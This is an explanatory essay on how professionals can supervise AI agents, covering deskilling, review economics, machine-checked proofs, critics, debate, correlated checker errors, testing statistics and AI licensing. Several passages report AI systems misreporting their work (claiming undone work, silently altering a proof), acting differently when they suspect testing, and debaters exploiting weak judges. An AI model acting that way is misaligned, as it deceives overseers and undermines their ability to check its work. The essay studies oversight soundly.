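Studies of experts provide little evidence about trainees who never learned to work unaided, because these trainees lack the earlier skill that an experienced doctor may recover after getting out of practice.

Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by searching for cases, reviewing documents and writing first drafts, and junior auditors by tracing figures to invoices and reading contracts and minutes. These are the tasks firms most want to give to agents. A firm that does so may hire fewer juniors, or it may hire as many as before and have them check the agent's drafts instead of writing their own. The second change is harder to notice because the firm still has trainees who appear busy.

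There is little evidence from either profession. *To Restrict or Not to Restrict* (2026), from the Law School Academic Support Blog, draws on conversations with only two lawyers about hiring and AI, though the phrase "preparing without learning" in its title describes the worry well. In the Minnesota experiment, AI often improved students' weaker memos. That helps the client but makes it harder for a partner to tell from a memo whether a junior is learning. UK audit firms are only beginning to use agents, so inspections cannot yet show any effect on trainees.

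The Norwegian trial has the most direct evidence on learners, though from another profession. Its seven less experienced doctors found a larger polyp in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. Their apparent gain after they stopped using AI almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had performed the examinations. AI helped the doctors perform better while they used it and did not make them worse afterwards, but it did not clearly teach them anything. All seven had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies when the trial began, so the trial does not show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the first day.

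Any damage would also take years to appear. Suppose an audit firm hires 100 trainees a year, and 20 of them become managers six years later. If it hires only 40 in 2027, it will have eight new managers in 2033, unless a larger share of them stay. Until then it will look more profitable and no less competent. If it noticed the shortage only in 2033, it would need another six years to train more managers, and it couldn't recruit them from rivals that had made the same cut.

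Under current entry rules, an aspiring solicitor could spend much of the two years of work experience correcting an agent's drafts and still qualify. A regulator could require trainees to research and draft a certain number of documents without AI, much as trainee surgeons log the operations they perform.

### What airlines ask of pilots

Rogelberg draws a comparison with aviation, where airline pilots have long supervised automation that does most of the flying. US rules require these pilots to keep their skills current. A pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days, or requalify. Airlines must also train pilots in a simulator to fly manually in difficult conditions, including slow flight and the loss of reliable airspeed readings. The airspeed exercise resembles the start of the Air France Flight 447 disaster in 2009, when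 the aircraft's speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died.

These rules specify which skills pilots must practise and how often. Simulator sessions also let an instructor see how well pilots perform, which continuing education hours do not.

Supervisors may need to practise judgment more than routine execution. In a 2014 study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks the automation usually handled, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If professional work is similar, a lawyer who has not drafted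 a contract for two years will still write good clauses but may forget to consider which clauses the deal needs.

An equivalent rule for auditors who supervise the FRC's contract-scoring tool might require each of them to assess three contracts every 90 days without seeing the tool's scores. A specialist would then review their assessments with them. At an hour a contract, the reading would take about 12 hours a year. Contracts that the tool had scored as low-risk would be the best choice, because the exercise would also check contracts that auditors otherwise seldom open.

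The comparison with pilots has limits. When an autopilot disconnects, an alarm sounds and the pilot may have seconds to act. A lawyer supervising an agent usually has hours or days, but no alarm sounds when the agent misses a clause. Professionals who supervise agents therefore need less practice than pilots at taking over in an emergency and more at noticing that something is wrong.

The Polish study also suggests that unaided practice may not be enough to maintain skill. After the doctors began using the AI tool, they still performed 47% of their examinations without it, far more than any regulator is likely to require, but their detection rate fell. If AI caused the decline, they needed something more than unaided practice. That may have been feedback, since a doctor who misses a polyp does not usually find out. Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend monitoring performance as well as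 regular practice without AI.

### Which skills a supervisor can afford to lose

Losing a skill is not always a problem. Few lawyers can still find a case quickly in a printed digest, and few engineers can use a slide rule, but their clients are no worse off. If an AI tool is always available and the professional does better with it, how well they work without it may not matter much.

The second condition is easy to overlook. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI and in 22.4% when they worked without it during the same months. Before AI was introduced, they had found them in 28.4%. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance after adjusting for other factors, and the workload problem applies here too. Still, a hospital that compared only the two later figures would conclude that the tool was helping, without noticing that its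 doctors might have done just as well before they had it.

A supervisor needs a skill if losing it would let through errors that no other dependable check would catch. They also need it if they would have to take over from the agent at short notice and a delay would cause harm. Applied to the examples used so far, the test gives mixed results:

| Skill | If the supervisor lost it | Needed for supervision? |
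|---|---|---|
| Adding up a ledger by hand | A calculator would still catch the error | No |
| Working out a beam's bending moment by hand | A tested program could do it, but the engineer might not notice an absurd result | A rough estimate is enough |
| Knowing that a contract can shorten the time allowed to sue | A memo with accurate citations could give the wrong deadline | Yes |
| Seeing that a rebate works like a refund | Risky contracts would get low scores and nobody would open them | Yes |
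| Finding polyps without AI | The doctor would miss what the tool missed, and could not work safely if it failed mid-examination | Yes |

North Carolina's rule that engineers must be able to reproduce an AI output without AI is stricter than this test, because it requires them to keep even skills that a tested program could replace. If people disagree about whether reviewers need a skill, a firm could give the same planted errors to reviewers who have it and to otherwise similar reviewers who don't. If both groups catch the same share, the firm can probably stop maintaining the skill in people who already know the work.

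Professions should be slow to drop a manual skill from training, even when practitioners may no longer need it. An engineer may never again have to size a beam by hand, but may have learned to recognise an absurd answer by sizing several hundred. Nobody yet knows whether a trainee could learn this as well by checking beams that an agent has sized.

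## When a supervisor cannot check the output

A supervisor can keep every skill the job needs and still be unable to check an agent's work. The agent may produce more than anyone could read, or act before anyone has time to read its work, or the work may be too hard for the supervisor to judge even with unlimited time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, gives speed and lack of expertise as the reasons human supervision does not scale easily.

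These obstacles need different remedies. A firm can deal with volume by hiring more reviewers. Extra reviewers do not help when an agent closes a valve in a water network two seconds after a pressure spike, because any engineer would need at least a minute to read the sensor data. The engineer can either make the agent wait for approval, which may let a pipe burst, or decide beforehand what it may do alone. Neither more staff nor more time would help an accountant check a month-end closing task that they would get wrong themselves.

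### What 40 hours of review buys

Volume is the easiest obstacle to quantify. In this invented example, an agent handles 400 cases a day and gets 2% of them, or eight, wrong. Checking a case takes six minutes, so checking them all takes 40 hours, a day's work for five people. The reviewers catch 70% of the errors.

The vendor then releases a better agent that gets only 0.2% of cases wrong. Its errors are rarer and less obvious, and the reviewers now catch just 25% of them.

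| Per day | First agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 8 | 0.8 |
| Hours of review | 40 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Errors left | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Hours of review per error caught | About 7 | 200 |

Clients are safer than before, but hardly any of the improvement comes from the reviewers. With no review at all, the better agent would leave 0.8 errors a day, a third of the number that remained after a full check of the first agent's work. Review now catches fewer errors mainly because the agent makes fewer. Even if the reviewers still caught 70% of them, they would catch only 0.56 a day.

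Reviewers also overturn correct answers. Review does more harm than good if they overturn more than one in 70 of the first agent's correct answers, or more than one in 2,000 of the better agent's.

The comparison so far treats every error as equally bad. If reviewers cost $100 an hour, the firm pays about $700 for each of the first agent's errors they catch and $20,000 for each of the better agent's. Paying $20,000 is far too much to correct a misspelt name, but it is a low price for catching an error that would have caused a stroke.

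Errors may also become more severe as they become rarer. A better agent stops making the slips that anyone would notice, so its remaining errors may come mostly from unusual cases where more is at stake. If the first agent's average error costs $1,000 and the better agent's costs $50,000, review prevents $10,000 of harm a day with the better agent, up from $5,600, even though it catches far fewer errors. On these figures, the better agent is also more dangerous, because it causes $40,000 of harm a day before review, compared with $8,000 for the first agent.

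A firm therefore needs to know how often the agent makes errors, how often its reviewers catch them, and what the errors cost. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. The large UK audit firms would have struggled to measure it in 2024, when they did not formally monitor how their tools affected audit quality.

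### Five ways to check an output

Some outputs are hard to produce and easy to check, and others are hard in both respects. It helps to sort them by what a person would have to do to find out if they are right:

| How a person can check | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up | A lawyer confirms that a cited case exists | The case does not support the point |
| Recalculate it or prove it formally | An engineer recomputes the bending moment in a beam | The load was wrong from the start |
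| Wait for results | An auditor sees whether customers paid the debts that an agent judged sound | The company published its accounts months ago |
| Ask an equal expert | A second specialist reviews a treatment plan for someone with both heart and kidney disease | Both specialists overlook the same thing |
| Nobody can check it now | An engineer judges whether a nuclear waste store will stay sealed for 10,000 years | Nobody alive will find out |

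Most documents contain claims that have to be checked in different ways. In the memo on the broken California contract, a supervisor can look up the four-year limit in a statute and calculate the expiry date. Deciding whether the one-year clause is enforceable takes a lawyer's judgment, and the client can learn how a court would rule only by suing. A supervisor therefore has to sort the individual claims by how they can be checked, because sorting whole documents would put nearly all of them in the hardest class.

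Later results are less useful than they look, since they often cover only the option that was chosen. If a client settles on an agent's advice, there will be no trial to show whether the client would have won.

Even a simple check may pass a false claim, or the person may carry it out wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats these two failures separately. If a check done properly passes at most 10% of false claims, and people do it wrongly at most 5% of the time, at most 15% of false claims will get through. These percentages are invented. A firm could estimate real ones for a task such as looking up citations, but this would be much harder for an instruction such as "use your professional judgment".

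### The gap between verifiable and open-ended work

AI systems have improved fastest on work that is easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

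Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese repost of a Nature Portfolio article, reports that Kapoor's team tested a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 by giving it the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The papers' authors scored the results two and one out of six. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and produced a respectable literature review, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when its method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. Two papers are a small sample, stronger models have appeared since, and some researchers thought tighter controls on the system would have fixed part of the problem.

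*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a larger test that supports the same conclusion. Nine frontier agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, and scientists from US national laboratories set the conditions for an acceptable follow-up. None of the 135 follow-ups met every condition. 114 of them failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

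That last result is mildly encouraging for supervisors, because someone who lacked the expertise to judge the science but had access to the records could have caught many of the false claims by checking the paper against those records. A supervisor should likewise be able to catch an agent that says it reviewed 300 documents when its log shows 240.

In another experiment, 936 agents in 35 laboratories spent 12 weeks writing and reviewing studies. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that human raters scored the studies higher than recent human preprints on rigour and lower on novelty and significance. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) points out that every result could be checked by running code. Few legal opinions or treatment plans can be checked this way, so a professional should be wary of an agent's reputation if it comes mostly from programming and mathematics.

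### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematics in 2026 shows how far checking can go when the supervisor does not understand the work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that in a formal proof, software checks every step down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular such software among mathematicians.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge had produced the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean code, with the company's model Claude. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, the people who maintain and use Lean had certified the proof.

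The certificate *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) rests on four checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the theorem as stated in Lean's standard mathematical library. Several proof checkers accepted every step. Machines could do all but the fourth check, for which experts in Lean and number theory had read the library's statement of the hypothesis and agreed that it meant what mathematicians mean by it.

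That reading matters because a formal statement can be wrong even when it looks right. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A short Lean version states this for "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and Lean will reject any attempt to prove it.

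A mistake in the other direction is worse, because if the formal statement is true but weaker than the intended one, a valid proof of it can still pass every machine check. In November OpenAI published a paper on how fast computers can multiply large grids of numbers. According to Torres, its theorem covers methods that use division, but the accompanying Lean code covers only methods without it. Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 sets of Lean code that OpenAI released with its papers in October do not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said they did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

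Even reading the statement can be a large job. In one recent algebra proof, the definitions behind the main statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

The written explanation needs its own check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without mentioning the change. The resulting Lean proof was valid, but the written argument was still wrong. The researchers found similar mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. They do not allege that the paper is wrong, only that the code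 does not verify the paper's reasoning.

Checking software can also have faults. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Developers responded by writing additional independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

The same limit applies to the steel beam. Even with a formal proof that the W16×31 is strong enough, the engineer would still have to check whether the floor braces it.

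Most professional questions cannot be stated formally and proved, since nobody can write "a reasonable settlement" in Lean. Where a question can be, a supervisor could rely on the result without following how the agent reached it, as mathematicians are doing now. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirms that all 175,187 files compile, but a 265-page draft guide to the argument still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. North Carolina's reproduction rule would not let engineers do this. The rule has some merit, because a client or a court may want reasons as well as a correct answer.

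### AI critics

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. The simplest is to have a second AI system criticise the first one's work. For example, the second system might read the memo on the California contract and point to the clause that cuts the time limit to one year. A lawyer who would never have thought to look for such a clause can then read it in the contract, which is easier than searching for the problem.

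AI critics find many of the errors in documents. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The best model found 71.6% of planted errors, and all the models together found 83.3%. The AI reviewers concentrated on technical details, while human reviewers raised more of the broader concerns.

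Litvak did not measure false alarms, and combining every system's objections also combines their mistakes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study that had already run into this problem. McAleese and colleagues trained AI critics to find bugs in code. The AI critiques were preferred to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained a model's own errors, but the critics also invented bugs. People working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone, so the human reviewer still helped.

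Critics could greatly change the earlier arithmetic. If we continue with invented numbers, a critic reads all 400 of the better agent's cases and flags ten, which include 70% of the real errors. The reviewers read only those ten, which takes an hour, and recognise half the real errors among them. They catch 0.28 errors a day, compared with 0.2 when they spent 40 hours reading everything. Nearly half of the remaining 0.52 errors are in cases that no person has opened.

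AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, used a process like this to check reviews written by AI. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a critic model looked for problems and the organisers inspected every review it flagged. They also took a random sample of 100 reviews and used software to look for invented citations. The sample was important because it could reveal problems in reviews that the critic had passed.

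AI critics also lack information that only the client or the supervisor has. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which users had to point out problems that several layers of AI critics had missed in 7.9% of sessions. Sometimes the work was technically correct but did not match what the user wanted and had never said. A lawyer who knows that a client would rather lose money than appear in court can catch a mismatch that even a better critic would miss without that information.

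### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. This is meant to make a false argument easier to recognise, because a capable opponent is attacking it. For the California memo, one system would argue that the client had a year left to sue and the other that the time had run out. The second system would have a strong incentive to quote the clause.

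*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 non-experts acted as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological developments in three turns of no more than 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and judges could question it, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

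The gain is real, but the judges were choosing between two answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Combining several people's votes in a weighted tally raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A professional who has to answer for the result needs much better odds than that. The single adviser's failure is still a warning, because most supervisors have only one agent explaining its own answer.

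The advantage of debate also depends on whether the judge lacks information or understanding. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without such a gap, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This suggests debate may suit a lawyer whose agent has read 5,000 pages that the lawyer has not, but is less promising for a lawyer who could read every page and still not understand the tax rules in them.

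Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. So a firm cannot assume that a weaker model will be an adequate judge.

A skilled debater may also win with a bad argument. Carro and colleagues describe earlier work in which AI debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its weaknesses. In their own study, judges in the minority on a panel of similar judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite happened on more varied panels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger, though debate did best for a given gap in ability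 between supervisor and system.

### Breaking the work into parts

Decomposition splits a task into pieces small enough for someone to check. The FRC's board-minutes tool does this in a modest way by summarising each meeting separately. A more ambitious version, called recursive reward modelling, uses AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems in a chain that ends with human judgment. Developers can also train a model to score each step of an agent's reasoning instead of only the final answer.

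Scoring steps works best when somebody can verify the answer to each step, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to rank this approach against debate or recursive reward modelling for agents in real use.

Some errors arise only from how the parts of an output relate to each other. In the FRC's example, a reviewer who checked each internal control separately would approve them all and miss that several depended on the same employee. Someone still has to review the whole output, and that is often the step that requires an expert.

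### When the checker makes the same mistake

All of these methods are weaker if the AI that checks the work tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that did it. If an agent fails to treat a volume rebate like a refund, a critic built on a similar model may miss the error. The auditor would then be more confident in a wrong answer because two systems agreed on it.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far AI judges share their errors. Among ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, where 0 would mean unrelated and 1 identical. That sounds low, but it means the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure:

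10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

By the same formula, no number of judges with this correlation could provide more information than about 4.8 independent judges, so a firm that bought a hundred AI opinions would get mostly repetition.

Buying the checker from another vendor gives only limited protection, because models from different developers can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Hossain and colleagues found the strongest dependence among accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. Even a different type of system may make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs.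 LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model.

The overlap is only partial, which is why Litvak's systems together found 93 errors while the best one alone found 71. A second system is still worth having if it raises objections that a person can verify. Its agreement is worth much less, because a lawyer can look up a clause that the system flags but has nothing to look up when it reports no problems.

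A checker may be more independent if it works from different evidence. For example, an AI system that reads the hospital's laboratory results could catch an error in a prescription renewal that another system based only on the patient's answers, even if both systems ran on the same model.

Hossain and colleagues recommend testing any checker on a small set of trusted examples to estimate its accuracy and find the mistakes it shares with other checkers. Somebody has to know the right answers to those examples, and for open-ended work that may take an expert at least as good as the agent.

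The methods also have little track record. Simple AI checks, such as the one that replaced manual approval in Claude Code, are already in daily use. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no research on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output. A regulator that required debate or decomposition today would be asking law firms and hospitals to adopt methods that frontier AI companies are not known to use in production.

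## Standards that do not rely on checking every output

Professionals already rely on much work that they could not redo themselves. A surgeon relies on a pathologist's report when operating, and a structural engineer accepts a laboratory's soil strength figures. Auditing has unusually detailed rules for relying on such work, because company accounts contain figures that few accountants could estimate, such as the value of a mine or the cost of future pensions.

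### How auditors rely on outside experts

The international auditing standard ISA 620 lets auditors use the work of an expert in a field other than accounting or auditing, but the auditors remain solely responsible for the audit opinion. For example, if an insurer sets aside £400 million in its accounts for future claims, the auditor might hire an actuary to make an independent estimate.

The auditor must first assess the actuary's competence, capabilities and objectivity: whether the actuary has the right expertise, can apply it to this job, and has any interest in the insurer that might bias the estimate. The auditor also has to understand actuarial work well enough to set the task and judge the result. The auditor then evaluates whether the estimate is reasonable and fits the other evidence, and looks at the important assumptions, methods and source data.

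New provisions on external experts in IESBA's ethics code take effect in December 2026 and will require auditors to do more to evaluate an expert's objectivity, according to Accounting Today's *IESBA offers guidance on using external experts, sustainability assurance*. An accountant who cannot establish that an expert is competent, capable and objective must not use the expert's work.

The auditor can do all of this without repeating the actuary's calculations, and gets much of the assurance from knowing who did the work. The final evaluation would probably expose an estimate that was 30% too low, but it could easily miss one that was 5%, or £20 million, too low.

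### Putting an agent through the same steps

Under ISA 620 an expert is a person or an organisation, so an AI agent does not qualify. The expertise must also lie outside auditing, which would exclude an agent that did ordinary audit work. The standard's steps for relying on an expert still show what makes reliance reasonable, and an agent does badly on most of them.

An actuary's qualification is evidence of competence across a field, but agents perform so unevenly across tasks that the auditor would need the agent's test results for this kind of estimate.

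Objectivity is a subtler problem. An agent owns no shares in the insurer, so it would pass any check of financial interests. But the insurer may have used the same model, or a similar one, to arrive at £400 million, and the two estimates could then share the same mistakes. Language models also tend to lean towards the answer a user seems to expect, so an auditor who mentions the £400 million in the instructions may get the same figure back.

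Setting the task also takes more knowledge, because the auditor has to understand the agent as well as actuarial work. An actuary who receives a confusing instruction will usually phone to ask, but an agent may guess and carry on. An actuary can also explain how they reached a figure, while an agent will readily give an explanation that may not match what it did.

The final step, evaluating the result, carries over best to AI agents. The auditor can compare the agent's estimate with past claims and trace its source data, just as with an actuary's estimate. But auditors have never had to rely heavily on this step alone. If the earlier steps provide little assurance, the auditor has to get more of it from judging the result, which someone who is not an actuary is poorly equipped to do.

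### How a test could replace review

The obvious substitute for a credential is a large test. A lawyer who checks 300 summaries and finds no errors can rule out an error rate above about 1%, and the same reasoning works for any number of cases. If an agent gets a proportion *p* of cases wrong, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

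(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a limit of 0.1%, the firm needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

This test is demanding even for a good agent. An agent that averages one error per 2,000 cases has half the error rate the limit allows, but it would get through 3,000 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. If it makes one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would need around 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

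A bad agent can also pass a test by luck. An agent that errs on average once in 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. If a vendor tests 14 equally bad versions, it will more likely than not get at least one error-free run to advertise. Anyone relying on the result therefore needs to know how many other tests the vendor ran.

At six minutes a case, the rate in the earlier review example, testing the agent on 3,000 cases would take 300 hours. Reviewing all 400 of the agent's daily cases would take that many hours in less than eight days. Testing therefore seems to take much less time than reviewing every case, but six minutes may not be enough to establish the right answer. If a specialist needs an hour for each case, the test takes 3,000 hours.

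### What the 3/n rule assumes

The cases must be independent. Suppose a firm tests an agent on 3,000 contracts from 30 companies, and each company uses its own template for all 100 of its contracts. An agent that misreads a template will misread it 100 times. The test then contains closer to 30 independent cases, and the limit is nearly 10% instead of 0.1%.

The test cases must also represent the work the agent will do. A kind of contract that makes up 2% of the firm's work would supply only 60 of the 3,000 cases, so even if the agent made no errors on those 60, its error rate on that kind of contract could still be as high as about 5%. If those contracts are the most valuable, the firm should test many more of them than their share of the work would supply.

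The model must stay the same. After a vendor's update, the firm could rerun the 3,000 cases, but it would need some new ones in case the vendor had tuned the model to the old set.

Finally, the testers must recognise an error when they see one. If they notice only a quarter of the errors, 3,000 apparently clean cases support an error-rate limit of 0.4% rather than 0.1%. If no one can judge the work, the rule gives no limit. The method therefore helps most when there is too much work to check but someone could establish the right answer to each case with enough time, and much less when the work is too hard to judge.

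Models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently from how they behave in real use, which further weakens this kind of evidence.

### Licensing the AI provider

Few doctors or small law firms could run a test of this size. A regulator could instead test a system once on behalf of everyone who uses it. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has based its model act for medicine on this idea. Version 2.1, from September 2026, would let a state license a company to treat patients through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a person supervising each case.

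Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a process in which a company first gets a provisional licence for two years. It earns a full one when its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The state has 90 days to decide on an application. If the state misses the deadline, the company can get a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

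The Cicero Institute argues that patients already get medical advice from consumer apps that no one regulates. Its policy summary, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, argues that a licensed provider would at least have to carry malpractice insurance, so an injured patient would have someone to claim against. *Healthcare workers warn*, from the AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, reports clinicians' fears that the act would weaken patient protections and let AI replace licensed staff.

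Under the August version, the state could require doctors to review a set number of cases before it relaxed supervision. Companies would report on performance every year, and the state could suspend a licence if results got worse. Companies would also have to keep a record of each version of their system for two years, so that inspectors could replay a decision. However, that duty does not cover parts the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, even though those parts are the most likely to change without the company's knowledge.

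Limits on the number of patients also have a large exception. A company could treat someone with a severe condition or several chronic ones despite a cap, if the patient consented and a doctor vouched for the need. These patients may have the fewest alternatives, but they are also likely to differ most from the test cases.

The act would make it harder to set competence standards for supervising doctors. No other licensing board could adopt conduct rules that had the effect of restricting reliance on a licensed AI provider. If a medical board required doctors to see the AI's test results before relying on it, that rule might be invalid. Each company offering supervised or autonomous care would need a medical director to oversee safety, but the August text requires only that the director be a doctor in good standing, not that they know anything about AI.

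Nonalgorithmic describes the medical director as shielded from the AI's decisions. This slightly overstates the protection, because the clause only prevents the director's title from creating liability by itself. A director who ignored repeated reports of harm could presumably still face a negligence claim.

### Licensing a function or regulating a product

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to approve AI systems without treating them as doctors. Under its framework of 13 October 2026, AI would earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through continued performance. Nonalgorithmic points to a footnote in which the AMA defines licensure as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". The AMA has also adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, which it explains in the article "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

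Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, rejects the comparison with clinicians more directly. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), an account of his article in *JAMA Health Forum*, says an agent remains "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any clinician could. Sharfstein wants independent checks of companies' claims and close attention to the conditions of use. For example, patients may reasonably trust an agent that adjusts their blood pressure medicine on their own doctor's recommendation, but the same software could be riskier for people who have no doctor.

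The statistics of testing support Sharfstein's emphasis on conditions of use, since an error-free test on one group of patients proves little about another. They also support the AMA's idea of approving a defined function. The Cicero Institute's act is partly consistent with both, because it limits a licensed AI to the uses for which the company has validated it. It differs more sharply on responsibility, because its licence attaches to a company, whereas a doctor's licence attaches to a person whom a tribunal can question about a decision.

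A licence also cannot settle how a particular hospital uses a system. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a researcher named Bergman proposes a federal office, funded by developers' fees, to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. According to the interview, regulators review the model, but the risk to patients arises where a hospital deploys it. So even if a system had a national certificate, someone at the hospital would need to test it on local patients.

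### Blame without control

Most rules in this field keep a named person responsible for what an agent does. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this can protect the technology at the person's expense. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed whether the system had signalled a valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, and the operators misjudged what was happening. Many people blamed the accident on operator error, though the panel's design had helped to cause it.

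*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and similarly concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies ask of them. The policies still make faulty systems look acceptable, because a person is supposedly watching. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

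The experiments on catching errors give this objection considerable support. If a firm's staff must approve an agent's commands but catch fewer than one in seven of the dangerous ones, their approval mainly establishes whom to blame. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in hospitals, where an agent may update a patient's medication list with only nominal supervision from a clinician. Most academic medical centres designed their rules for AI that gives advice rather than AI that acts.

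But holding professionals responsible can also give them more control. A doctor who could lose their licence over a bad tool has a strong reason to ask for test results, insist on more time, or refuse to use the tool. If enough doctors refuse, the vendor has to improve the product or lose sales. If doctors were not liable, this pressure would disappear, and the decision would be left to managers who never meet the patients.

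Doctors' behaviour suggests that they do feel the pressure. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that they are seeking protection from liability for AI errors. The Federation of State Medical Boards was concerned that fear of liability would discourage doctors from using helpful tools. Liability therefore probably leads some professionals to refuse AI, but it does little to help them tell an unsafe tool from a safe one.

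The reply works only for people who are free to refuse. A partner in a law firm can decline to buy an agent, but a junior doctor can't opt out of one that the hospital has built into its patient record system, and holding that doctor liable puts little pressure on the vendor. California's SB 903, a bill on AI in mental health care that legislators sent to the governor in September 2026, reflects this difference by making employers responsible for how a tool is deployed when they require staff to use it.

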